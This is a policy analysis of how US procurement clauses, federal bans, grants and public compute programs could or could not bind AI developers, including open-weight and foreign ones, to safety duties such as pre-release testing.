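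The leading case gives presidents considerable freedom. In 1978, President Carter ordered agencies to deny large contracts to companies that did not comply with voluntary wage and price guidelines. The guidelines covered all of a company's business, including its private sales. In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the order because it found a "sufficiently close nexus", or link, between the guidelines and economical procurement, since slower inflation would reduce the government's costs.

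More recent cases have split the appeals courts. In September 2021, President Biden ordered agencies to require COVID-19 vaccination for many contractors' employees. The government argued that vaccinated workers would miss fewer days, which would make contractors more efficient. The Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits kept the mandate blocked for the parties before them. They doubted that a purchasing law let the president regulate the health of contractors' employees. The Fifth and Eleventh Circuits also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress for executive policies of vast economic and political significance.

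The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *Mayes v. Biden* (2023). It saw the president as a customer choosing terms for the government's own contracts, and found the link to efficiency sufficient. Biden withdrew the mandate a month later, and the court vacated its decision because the dispute was over.

Biden's 2021 order for a $15 minimum wage on federal contracts divided the courts along different lines:

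| Appeals court | Vaccine mandate | $15 minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit | Blocked, 2022 | Upheld, 2025 |
| Sixth Circuit | Blocked, 2023 | – |
| Ninth Circuit | Upheld, 2023; decision later vacated | Rejected, 2024 |
| Tenth Circuit | – | Upheld, 2024 |
| Eleventh Circuit | Blocked, 2022 | – |

The Tenth Circuit accepted the argument that better pay would improve the quality and stability of the work. The Ninth Circuit held that the act's statement of purpose does not by itself give the president any power, so a good argument about efficiency is not enough. In January 2025 the Supreme Court declined to review the Tenth Circuit's decision, and two months later President Trump revoked the wage order, so the disagreement about the act remains unresolved.

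These cases suggest that a president could easily require testing of delivered models, because a buyer that checks a product before relying on it is plainly trying to spend money well. The Ninth Circuit's reading could still create problems for a government-wide order, but agencies would have their own authority to set specifications.

The link is weaker for a safety framework that covers all models. The government could argue that a developer with poor security is an unreliable supplier, as a theft or serious accident could force the developer to withdraw a model that agencies depend on. *Kahn* supports this argument because the wage and price guidelines also applied outside federal work.

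Pre-release access to every model would probably be the hardest condition to justify. Its main purpose would be to protect the public and critical infrastructure, and the saving to agencies would be indirect. A court that doubted the vaccine mandate might see the condition as an industry-wide licensing system written as a purchasing rule. The government could answer that it is a major target of cyberattacks, but this would more easily justify access to models with strong hacking abilities than access to every model.

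An agency would not need the president's authority under the 1949 act to impose the duty in a single purchase. But procurement law generally allows restrictive terms only to the extent that the agency needs them or another law authorizes them. A losing bidder could protest that tests of Osprey are irrelevant to an application that runs on Heron. The Pentagon's "other transaction" agreements are exempt from most of these rules, so company-wide terms may be easier to negotiate there.

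### What Congress could add

If Congress wrote a company-wide condition into law, nobody would have to prove a link to efficient procurement. Congress could define the covered models and affiliates, apply the same terms to grants, and set penalties that do not depend on the price of a contract. It could also give GSA the statutory authority it would need to demand annual certifications. Congress could also use its power over interstate commerce to regulate developers directly, whether or not they sell to the government.

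A close copy of Section 508, the accessibility law that Tillipman offers as a template, would cover only the technology that agencies buy, so it would not reach Osprey. Section 889 of the 2019 defense authorization act is a better model for a company-wide duty. Since August 2020, it has barred agencies from contracting with companies that use certain equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese manufacturers, even in private work unrelated to the contract.

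Congress would still have to word an AI law carefully. The implementing rules for that ban apply to the company that signs the contract, not to its parent or sister companies, so a similar AI law could cover a public-sector subsidiary and miss the developer that owns it. The First Amendment would also still apply, since an act of Congress required the HIV/AIDS pledge that the Supreme Court struck down.

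## Do conditions reach developers whose model weights are public?

When an agency uses an open-weight model, a condition in its contract normally binds the company that runs the model, not the company that trained it. That is enough to protect the agency's data. But a safety duty such as testing has to apply before the developer publishes the weights, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. A developer with its own federal agreement could accept such a duty there, as a condition covering all its models.

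### From a download to a federal contract

Suppose Northgate, the invented developer, publishes the weights of a third model, Wren, under a standard open license. The integrator building the Energy Department's workplace safety application downloads the weights and installs them on its own servers. It then adapts Wren to answer questions about safety rules and sells the finished service to the department.

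The integrator has a contract with the government, but Northgate has signed nothing, receives no payment or government data, and may never learn that the department uses Wren. The open license mainly gives the integrator permission to use the model. ACT, which speaks for small technology companies, says in its *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) that such licenses typically provide software "as is" and disclaim responsibility for it. The integrator therefore has no agreement through which it could pass a federal duty on to Northgate.

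The integrator can meet most of the GSA clause alone. It controls the servers, so it can restrict access to the employees' questions, delete them when the contract ends and report a violation within 72 hours. Some duties are easier to meet than with a closed model. The integrator's copy of Wren changes only when the integrator changes it, so no developer can weaken the guardrails without the integrator's knowledge. Northgate can't retire that copy either, so the department can compare old and new versions for as long as it likes. And if the military ran Wren on its own network, Northgate couldn't switch it off, which would meet NSPM-11's requirement for suppliers.

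The integrator can also test Wren for dangerous capabilities. It can retrain a copy to remove the refusals Wren learned in training, which the customer of a closed model usually can't do. But it can start only after Northgate has published the weights, so only Northgate can run the test in time to withhold the model. If the integrator's results are alarming, the department can reject the application, but everyone else who has downloaded Wren can keep using it.

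Only Northgate could also have protected the weights from theft before publication, or controlled how its staff used Wren during development. ACT points out that contractors cannot audit the training decisions behind someone else's open-weight model. This is a problem even for the GSA clause's duty to train a model for accuracy, because the integrator had no say in Wren's original training.

### How the final GSA clause sorts open models

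The final clause defines three kinds of open technology, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. They differ in whether a contractor must pass on the terms about a model's origin, ownership, jurisdiction and foreign control.

| Category | What is public | Must the contractor pass on origin and foreign-control terms? | Must it pass on the rest of the clause? |
|---|---|---|---|
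| Fully open model | Architecture, parameters, code and all datasets for training, validation and testing | No | Only to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Open-weight model | Parameters, but not the training code and data | Yes, to subcontractors that handle government data | Only to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Open-LLM component | Source code that anyone may use, study, modify and redistribute | No | Only to subcontractors that handle government data |

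According to Will, open-weight models do not get the exception given to the other two categories. This is probably because outsiders can inspect the code and data behind a fully open model, but can learn little from the parameters alone about who made a model or how.

The exception is narrow and makes no difference to Northgate. If the integrator runs Wren itself, Northgate handles no government data, so it isn't a subcontractor and the clause's terms don't reach it, however much of Wren it has published. If the integrator instead pays a hosting company to run Wren, the host handles the data and must accept the clause, apparently including the terms on Wren's origin. If Northgate had also published all of Wren's code and data, the integrator could leave the origin terms out of the host's contract.

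Origin terms can cause trouble even for an American model. Developers routinely fine-tune an existing model, or distill it by training a smaller model on its outputs. Documentation often omits these connections, according to BSA's *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026), so a host might not be able to tell whether a foreign model contributed to Wren. BSA, which represents business software companies, objected to the June draft and wanted GSA to drop the origin restrictions on open models altogether, but GSA excused only some of the flow-downs.

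The definitions also leave a gap between open-weight and fully open models. Nvidia, for example, has published much but not all of the training data and code for its Nemotron models. They seem to fall between the two categories, and contractors may not know which rule applies. Few leading models are likely to qualify as fully open, because the definition requires the complete datasets.

### Who should answer for an open model?

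GSA's June draft counted anyone who published an LLM as an "LLM developer", so the integrator would have needed Northgate to agree to federal terms for a model the integrator had downloaded. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called this requirement unworkable for open-weight developers.

Nvidia's argument that duties should follow the data largely defended developers whose model weights are public. Bruce Andrews, its chief external affairs officer, wrote that the draft put the burden on a developer that might never receive any government data. He called this "the opposite of the safeguarding outcome GSA intends", Will reports. Nvidia said the rule would exclude these developers from government contracting because they could not comply. Speakers at GSA's July listening session made a similar case, according to Alston & Bird.

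Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, since it publishes models and sells the chips that others use to run them. But the concern is widespread. In its comment, Nvidia cited a July letter defending open-weight models, signed by more than 230 companies, including Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI. The signatories argued that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that open ones keep customers from depending on a single provider. ACT predicted that many small American developers would stop publishing models if doing so could expose them to federal duties.

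BSA makes the best reply to Nvidia, although its comments do not address Nvidia directly. BSA observed that most of the draft's requirements concern measures that only the original developer controls, and concluded that the clause should apply to developers and generally not to companies that build on their models. Palantir, which had signed the July letter, likewise objected to being held responsible for other companies' models on its platform. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement said that contractors can be responsible only for what they control and generally cannot guarantee a model's neutrality.

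Nvidia's principle suits a clause about data, but BSA is right that control over the model matters more for safety duties. However, BSA also says open-source developers "will not agree to government specific flowdown terms under any circumstances". If the integrator is exempt because it did not train Wren, and Northgate is exempt because it never signed anything, no company is responsible for how Wren was developed.

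GSA largely sided with Nvidia on flow-downs, but it is unclear whether the companies are satisfied. Nvidia and Palantir did not respond to questions about the final text, and Microsoft declined to comment (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

BSA also proposed replacing mandatory flow-downs with a duty to disclose which LLMs a service uses, so that the agency can decide whether to accept them. A safety condition could build on this by letting an agency refuse any service that uses a model whose developer has not published adequate pre-release test results. Northgate would not need to sign anything, and the integrator could check the published results. The federal ban on certain Huawei equipment similarly restricts what contractors may use without requiring Huawei's agreement.

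Such a rule would put only indirect pressure on Northgate, which may not mind losing federal users much if it earns nothing when an agency uses Wren. The pressure would be greater on a company like Nvidia, which can profit from the hardware that runs its models. The agency would also be relying on the developer's published account of its own tests, unless the condition required an outside assessor.

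Another limit applies to flow-downs at the Pentagon. Once the Pentagon publishes an official list of clauses, section 1824 of the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act bars it from requiring any clause not on the list in subcontracts for commercial products or services. In June 2026, three senators cited the section in a letter to GSA, objecting that main contractors could be liable for AI subcontractors with no direct federal contract. BSA argues that the limit will also apply when Pentagon offices order through GSA's contracts. If so, a safety clause meant for model developers would have to be on the Pentagon's list, or the Pentagon would have to contract with the developers directly.

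### Binding the company before it publishes

Procurement conditions could reach a developer that publishes a model's weights if it also sells the government a different model. OpenAI's contracts for ChatGPT, for example, could require it to test every model above a certain level of capability before release, including models whose weights it plans to publish. This duty would apply even if no agency ever downloaded the open model.

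Such a condition would come too late for OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, whose weights it published in August 2025. Their Apache 2.0 license gives users irrevocable permission to copy and modify them. Even if a developer could revoke its license, doing so would not delete the files from other people's computers. If OpenAI broke a promise about a later release, the government could cancel its contracts, but copies of that model would also remain in circulation.

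The timing of the duty therefore matters more than it does for a closed model. Northgate can add a filter or suspend access if it finds a flaw in Heron after launch, but it has to find any flaw in Wren before it uploads the weights. A condition for open models would need to require testing before publication, including tests of a version with its trained refusals removed, because users can remove them.

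OpenAI has already done something like this voluntarily. Before it published gpt-oss, it fine-tuned the larger model to perform as well as possible at biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version stayed below its "High" threshold for dangerous capabilities. A smaller developer might struggle to pay for the same work, but most companies near the frontier could probably afford it.

A mandatory waiting period could face a stronger First Amendment objection for open-weight models than for closed ones, because it would delay publication of the weights themselves. Requiring developers to test and report the results, while leaving the final decision on release to them, would be easier to defend.

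A safety clause would also need to define "developer" carefully. ACT warned that the definition in GSA's June draft could include outside security researchers and people who try early versions of a model. Imposing a developer's duties on them could discourage the testing that the clause was meant to secure.

Five American companies on the comparison list illustrate how much the result depends on a developer's other dealings with the government.

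| Developer | Open releases | Federal agreements | Could a company-wide condition cover its next open release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two gpt-oss models, August 2025; leading model closed | Defense and civilian | Yes, through a new or amended contract |
| Nvidia | Nemotron family, including Nemotron 3 Ultra | Classified networks; final contract not confirmed | Yes, if the contract is final or still to be signed |
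| Reflection AI | Planned; none by early July 2026 | Classified networks; final contract not confirmed | Yes, possibly before its first release |
| Meta | Llama family; leading model closed | GSA arrangement for Llama, which may involve no sale | Doubtful |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Inkling models, including Inkling 2 Small | None found | No |

Reflection offers the best opportunity to set conditions early. It had no public model two months after the Pentagon announced an agreement with it, so a condition signed then could have covered its first release. Meta would be harder to bind, even though it appears in GSA's program. Agencies can keep using the copies of Llama they have downloaded if the arrangement ends, so Meta would have little to lose by refusing new terms.

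Google, Microsoft and xAI keep their leading models closed but have published the weights of some smaller or older ones. Their federal agreements could impose the same duty.

For most of the companies in the table, such a duty would fill a gap in federal testing. OpenAI was the only one of the five with a CAISI testing agreement by May 2026. The June order's framework appears to leave out open models, although White House officials said in August that this could change as the technology advances, according to Will. Thinking Machines would also remain outside a company-wide condition, even if an integrator sold a service built on Inkling to every federal agency.

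## Can conditions bind foreign developers?

Procurement conditions cannot bind the five Chinese developers on the comparison list, because the US government has largely stopped buying from them. The conditions could bind Mistral, the French developer, which may still sell to American agencies. But Mistral has no known federal contract, so it would lose little by refusing the terms.

### Why a ban undercuts a condition

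Suppose the Energy Department wants its suppliers to test every new model for dangerous hacking abilities. Northgate, the invented American developer, might agree in order to keep selling Heron to the department. DeepSeek has no such reason to agree, because the department could not buy its models whether or not it ran the tests and published the results.

The ban may still be the better choice. It needs no cooperation from the company, and it protects government data against risks that a test might miss, such as a hidden backdoor. The government probably gave up little leverage by imposing it, since there is no sign that DeepSeek ever earned much from federal agencies. But a ban restricts only agencies and their contractors, so the excluded developer does not have to change its practices.

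The government could recover some leverage by telling an excluded company what it must do to return. But the government's main objections to DeepSeek concern Chinese law and servers in China, and DeepSeek cannot resolve either objection by testing its models.

### From American-only AI to foreign-control terms

The first draft of GSA's AI clause, from March 2026, would have shut out every foreign developer. GSA proposed that contractors and their service providers "must use only American AI Systems", which it defined as systems developed and produced in the United States. The draft also banned any component that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled. Jenner & Block warned contractors that this ban covered foreign open-source components.

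The rule treated Mistral the same as DeepSeek, and it could have applied to American products too. A California startup that had fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen would have been selling a foreign component. Even Gemini's status might have been unclear, because its developer, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London.

The June draft dropped the ban and treated adversaries differently from other foreign countries. Contractors would have had to "maximize" their use of models from companies incorporated in the United States and subject to its law, according to Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding* (2026). No foreign government could have the power to force disclosure of government data. Core components could not come from companies directed, influenced or controlled by an adversary government, such as China's. The draft allowed incidental foreign components.

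Under that text a contractor could apparently have used Mistral, although it would have had to favor American models. Whether it could have used Chinese developers' models depends on how one reads "maximize". Parker Poe presents the rule on adversaries as a separate, absolute requirement. Holland & Knight (2026) lists it among the criteria that contractors must maximize, which would leave a little room for exceptions. GSA seemed unsure that the draft was strong enough. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), it asked commenters whether the clause dealt adequately with the risk that a foreign owner could covertly change a model while the contractor stayed the same.

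The final clause, in force since October 19, still includes requirements on a model's origin, ownership, jurisdiction and foreign control. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains when contractors must pass these requirements on, but not what a foreign model must do to meet them. It is therefore unclear whether the June preference for American companies survived unchanged.

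The leading Chinese models are open-weight but not fully open, so they do not qualify for the clause's exception for fully open models. A company that hosts one of these models for a federal contractor and handles government data must accept the foreign-control terms, which bind the main contractor in any case.

### The bans on DeepSeek and other Chinese AI

The states acted first. By February 2025, governors or agencies in Texas, New York and Virginia had restricted DeepSeek, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). One governor's order barred state employees from using it on government devices, contractors from using it on state equipment, and anyone from using it over state wireless networks.

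Congress followed in December 2025 with section 1532 of the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act. The section names DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, but also bars the Pentagon from using or acquiring AI from any company based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or subject to those countries' influence or control, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). It therefore covers Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and Tencent without naming them. The defense secretary can grant waivers case by case, for purposes such as scientific research.

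Contractors also may not use the banned AI on defense or intelligence contracts. The law firm Freshfields points out that they will have to investigate who developed and owns each model. This can be difficult even with an American product. In March 2026 the American company Cursor acknowledged that it had built its coding model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A defense contractor whose engineers wrote software with Composer 2 would need to find out whether the Pentagon considered it Chinese AI.

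The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued the civilian ban in an order dated July 24, 2026, which the government published only on October 20, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026). The order requires civilian agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates and to remove their products from government systems. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that it also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". That phrase presumably covers an American application that runs on DeepSeek's weights, but it is less clear whether it covers a model trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

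An agency can ask for an exception within 60 days if, for example, removal would prevent it from carrying out a critical mission. If the 60 days ran from July 24, they ended on September 22, four weeks before the order became public.

DHS warns that DeepSeek collects users' personal information and that prompts entered into its applications could reach the Chinese government. These risks mostly concern DeepSeek's own service, because an integrator that installs the weights on its own servers need not send prompts to DeepSeek. DHS adds that the models themselves may contain malware or other vulnerabilities, which would justify banning the downloaded versions too. None of the reasons Bot Mutiny reports concerns DeepSeek's testing for catastrophic risks.

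The order rests on a 2018 law that created a council to review risky federal suppliers. After the council makes a recommendation, DHS can exclude a supplier from civilian agencies, the Pentagon can exclude it from defense agencies, and the Director of National Intelligence can exclude it from intelligence agencies, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). A standard contract clause then forbids contractors to supply the excluded company's products or use them to perform the contract. Contractors must also keep checking a government website for new orders, according to PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*.

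| Rule | Date | Government buyers covered | AI covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1532 | December 2025 | Pentagon | DeepSeek, High-Flyer and companies based in, or influenced by, China, Russia, Iran or North Korea |
| DHS order | July 24, 2026; published October 20 | Civilian agencies, except their national security and most sensitive intelligence systems | DeepSeek, its affiliates and products built on its models |
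| GSA clause | October 19, 2026 | Agencies buying language models through GSA contracts | Models that fail the terms on origin and foreign control |

These rules leave a gap for civilian agencies that buy outside GSA's contracts. The DHS order covers only DeepSeek, and no similar civilian order was found for Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai or Tencent. Such an agency might still be able to order an application built on Moonshot's Kimi. Few officials would want to defend that purchase, and a safety condition in the contract would bind the application's seller, not Moonshot.

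### How much capability is out of reach?

**DeepSeek** is the best-known of the Chinese developers and the main target of the bans. Chen (2026) reports in *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies* that news of the DHS order came a couple of days after the company released its latest model. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was among the leading open-weight models on Artificial Analysis' main index by November, but DeepSeek was not one of the seven highest-ranked labs in September.

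**Alibaba**'s Qwen3.8 was not in the same group of leading open-weight models, but the Qwen family has prominent American users. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company's customer service agent relied heavily on Qwen, which he called fast and cheap.

**Moonshot AI** ranked fifth among all labs in September, higher than any other Chinese developer. Its leading model is Kimi K3.1 Pro. Cursor's use of an earlier Kimi model shows how a Chinese model can reach American programmers under an American name.

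Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.3, ranked sixth in September, just ahead of Google. The Commerce Department put the company, then known as Zhipu, on its Entity List in January 2025. The listing restricts what American companies may export to Z.ai but does not stop them from using its models.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. If that average still holds, a dangerous capability that first appears in an American model in January will appear in a Chinese one around August. A condition on American developers would then delay the capability's spread by about seven months, which would help people fix vulnerable software but would not prevent the spread.

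Usage is harder to measure. In December 2025, OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, published a study of its traffic with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Chinese open-weight models had averaged about 13 percent of weekly use over the previous year and approached 30 percent in some weeks. OpenRouter has customers around the world, however, and its figures omit companies that run downloaded weights on their own servers. The figures therefore show substantial demand but don't measure how many American companies rely on Chinese models.

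How much AI capability lies beyond the reach of US procurement conditions depends on which models or labs are counted. None of the three highest-ranked models in November was Chinese, but two of the seven highest-ranked labs in September were. The five Chinese developers make up 29 percent of the comparison list and made three of the four leading open-weight models on the main index. The conditions could therefore cover the highest-ranked models but would miss most of the leading models that anyone can download.

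Conditions in American developers' contracts might still slow Chinese developers. Bot Mutiny reports that in September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese AI companies of extracting billions of tokens from American frontier models. The companies could use this text to distill their own models. A condition could require OpenAI or Anthropic to detect and block such extraction from their commercial services. It would have to apply to the whole company, because the extraction does not go through the version that agencies use. How much it would slow Chinese developers depends on how much of their progress comes from distillation, which outsiders cannot easily tell.

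### Mistral as an allied supplier

Being French does not bar Mistral from selling to federal agencies. France is one of the designated countries whose products agencies can buy under the Trade Agreements Act, which governs many larger purchases. Section 1532 does not cover French companies unless an adversary country influences or controls them. Microsoft has also offered Mistral's models on its cloud since 2024, so an agency might not need to deal with Mistral directly.

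Access is not guaranteed, however. The first exclusion order under the 2018 supply-chain law, issued in 2025, applied to the intelligence agencies and was against Acronis, a cybersecurity company based in Switzerland. Being based in Europe may therefore give a supplier little protection if officials believe it is a risk.

The French state is a more important customer for Mistral. In January 2026 France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives the military, the ministry's departments and several affiliated public bodies access to Mistral's models, software and services. The systems run on French-controlled infrastructure. Like NSPM-11, the US memorandum on military AI, the agreement is meant to prevent dependence on a supplier the government cannot control. France's concern is foreign suppliers, including American ones.

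Allied governments impose most of their safety duties through law rather than purchasing. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice, which sets out how developers can comply. The act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military purposes, but it still covers a general-purpose model that Mistral sells to businesses, even if an army also uses it.

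The European Commission also publishes model contract clauses for public bodies that buy AI, covering matters such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. But public buyers don't have to use them, and the clauses are product conditions, so they would not cover a model that Mistral kept for its own staff.

### What shared terms among allies could add

If the United States, France, Britain, Japan and other allies required the same safety tests in their contracts, a developer would lose more by refusing. Mistral could ignore an American clause, but not one that the French government also used. American developers would also find it harder to refuse, because they would be giving up business with several governments instead of one.

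Shared terms could also cut costs. Under the Common Criteria arrangement, about 30 countries, including the United States and France, recognize one another's security certificates for products such as firewalls and smart cards. A similar agreement for AI could let a developer take one test and use the result in every member country. However, Common Criteria certifies products against published requirements, and none exist yet for frontier models. Governments would also have to agree on who could see the results of tests for dangerous capabilities.

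Politics may be the bigger obstacle. The Pentagon wants models that it can put to any lawful use and that suppliers cannot switch off. European governments want to rely less on American suppliers. A common clause would probably have to avoid these disputes by covering only testing, protection of model weights and incident reporting.

We found no published proposal for allied governments to adopt common frontier safety terms in their purchasing. Allies have coordinated more visibly on excluding Chinese developers. Australia, for example, banned DeepSeek from government devices in February 2025. More such bans would deprive Chinese developers of more government customers but give them no reason to accept safety duties.

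### Would American customers bring foreign developers in?

A foreign developer that doesn't sell to the government might still meet federal terms to win American businesses as customers. Banks and hospitals could start asking for the same test results that agencies ask for, just as large private buyers began asking for accessibility documents after Section 508. A federal contractor might also prefer to use one approved model for all its work.

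The argument works reasonably well for Mistral, which wants American customers and reaches some of them through Microsoft. Microsoft has its own federal contracts to protect. If a clause made Microsoft responsible for the models it supplied to agencies, Microsoft could demand test results from Mistral. The extra cost should be modest because EU law already requires similar work, but for the same reason the American terms would change little about how Mistral develops its models.

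Procurement conditions work poorly on Chinese developers. These developers cannot meet section 1532's main requirement without ceasing to be Chinese companies, and moving abroad might not be enough if China could still influence them. American companies also don't need to buy anything from them. Airbnb, for example, can download Qwen and run it without Alibaba's help. The federal bans don't cover commercial work either, so a defense contractor that may not use Kimi on a Pentagon project can apparently still use it for a private client.

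Congress could close that last gap by copying its 2018 ban on Huawei equipment, which also covers contractors' private work. American cloud companies would then matter most. Amazon and Microsoft both have large federal contracts, and both began offering DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025. A company-wide condition could require them to host only models with adequate published safety tests, regardless of the developer's country. Unlike a ban, this would give Moonshot a reason to test Kimi, because passing would keep the model on the largest American clouds. Customers could still download a model that failed and run it themselves, but many would find it easier to choose another.

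## Would grants and public compute reach developers that sell nothing to the government?

Grants and public compute probably would not reach developers that sell nothing to the government. Two American developers on the comparison list, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, have no known federal sales, and both get their money and computing power from private companies. In the main federal research programs, large developers mostly provide computing power rather than receive it. Federal land is a more promising way to reach developers, because OpenAI plans to train frontier models at a site that is partly on Energy Department land.

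### The developers without federal sales

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues in June 2024 to build a safe superintelligent system without the distraction of selling products along the way. The company has raised more than $7 billion and is valued at $32 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia’s Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its ‘closely guarded research’* (2026) puts Nvidia's investment at $5 billion, which would be most of the money raised.

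SSI used mainly Google's chips before the Nvidia deal, according to a Chinese news report (卜, *前OpenAI首席科学家获英伟达"重仓"，安全超级智能迎来算力飞跃*). It expects to have ten times as much computing power within 12 months (Dina, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, 2026). It had no product in July 2026, although a Globes article suggested in August that one might be close (*SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, 2026).

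Thinking Machines Lab, run by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in its first funding round at a valuation of $12 billion, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia and Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab announce long-term AI partnership*. *Thinking Machines Lab Seeks $40B Valuation* (Park, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the company was seeking a valuation of $40 billion. In March 2026, NVIDIA agreed to supply it with at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, starting in early 2027. A gigawatt is roughly enough electricity for 750,000 homes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia to Invest in Thinking Machines Lab and Supply AI Chips* (2026).

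Thinking Machines releases the open-weight Inkling models and sells Tinker, a service for fine-tuning models. Researchers at Princeton, Stanford and Berkeley have used Tinker, according to Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab*. If a federal grant paid for some of that use, Thinking Machines would receive public money only as a supplier to the university that held the grant. Losing a few academic customers would also cost the company little.

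Neither startup had a CAISI testing agreement in May 2026. Neither is among the six signatories of the September White House accord listed in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), or among the first 24 partners in the Energy Department's Genesis Mission listed in *DOE Recruits 24 AI Giants for Genesis Mission, From OpenAI to NVIDIA* (Almeida, 2026). The Genesis partnership has since grown, so one of them may have joined later.

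Meta is a borderline case, because its arrangement with GSA for the Llama models may not involve a sale. It has moved closer to the government without one. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House was still pressing Meta to submit its models for voluntary review. In August the administration invited Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to review its draft testing framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). Meta then signed the September accord. Meta can pay for its own data centers out of advertising revenue, so it has no obvious need for a research grant.

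The government may be better able to reach the startups through their suppliers. Nvidia and Google have announced federal agreements, and a company-wide condition could in principle require them to provide very large amounts of computing power only to developers that test their models. Safe Superintelligence would have trouble avoiding a condition that bound both companies. But this would be much more ambitious than any condition now in force, and Nvidia and Google would have to accept restrictions on some of their most valuable commercial customers to keep their federal business.

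### The National AI Research Resource

The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. It gives researchers access to computing power, data and models that their own institutions can't afford. It is intended for users at universities, nonprofits and smaller institutions, according to GovCIO Media's *NSF Moves to Establish Permanent National AI Research Hub*.

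NSF is now making the program permanent. In September 2026 it awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations center (Bruch 2026). The money pays for management and coordination but, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, not for research or buying computers.

Companies supply some of the computing power. Government Executive (2026) names Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among the private partners that the program has linked with researchers. All three are providers and are on the comparison list.

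Suppose Northgate, the invented developer, donates computing credits to NAIRR, and a university researcher uses them to fine-tune a model for designing proteins. NSF could require the researcher to test that model for dangerous capabilities. The NAIRR operations center will run the program's national portal, according to the National Science Foundation's *NSF establishes operations center for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, so the portal's user agreement would be a convenient place for the requirement. But the requirement would not apply to Northgate's own models.

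NSF could also refuse donations from developers that don't accept safety duties. But Northgate could then keep its credits and lose only some goodwill, while the researchers would lose computing power.

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The Energy Department runs it, and developers take part mainly as partners and donors.

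The department's first agreements were memorandums of understanding with 24 organizations. FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils 24 AI research partners in Genesis Mission push* names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among them, and Almeida's list adds Nvidia and xAI. These seven are among the seventeen developers on the comparison list, but all of them have also had agreements to supply the government, so a safety duty in the memorandums would not have reached any additional developers on the list.

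By July 2026 the partnership included 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropic organizations, and its members had committed more than $800 million in support, according to the Department of Energy (2026). The support includes computing power, cloud credits, access to AI models and direct funding. The announcement does not give each company's share.

The Department of Energy also invited applications for $293 million in awards in March 2026, according to its *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission* (2026). Individual awards range from $500,000 to $5 million, according to Grantable's *The Genesis Mission*. The department selected 278 projects, of which universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four.

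Companies therefore lead about 7 percent of the projects. A frontier developer could be among the 19, but the awards are small for such a company. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* notes that the department did not announce the total value of the awards. If it awarded the full $293 million, the average project received just over $1 million.

The terms for these awards are more demanding than their size might suggest. In Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), the department published the standard text:

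- Foreign organizations cannot take part without a waiver, so the program is not an easy way to bind Mistral.
- The recipient and its parent company must not be owned or controlled by a country of concern.
- All work must take place in the United States unless the department grants a waiver, and recipients must pass this duty on to their subcontractors.
- The recipient must pass a review after six months to continue.
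- If the department finds a serious security risk that the recipient cannot reduce, it can withhold a payment, take one back or end the agreement.

One stated purpose of the agreement is to develop "self-improving AI models", but its articles on payment, intellectual property and research security don't require anyone to test those models for dangerous capabilities. The ownership rule shows that the department is willing to write terms that cover a recipient's parent company. It could word a safety duty the same way, if a frontier developer wanted the award enough to accept it.

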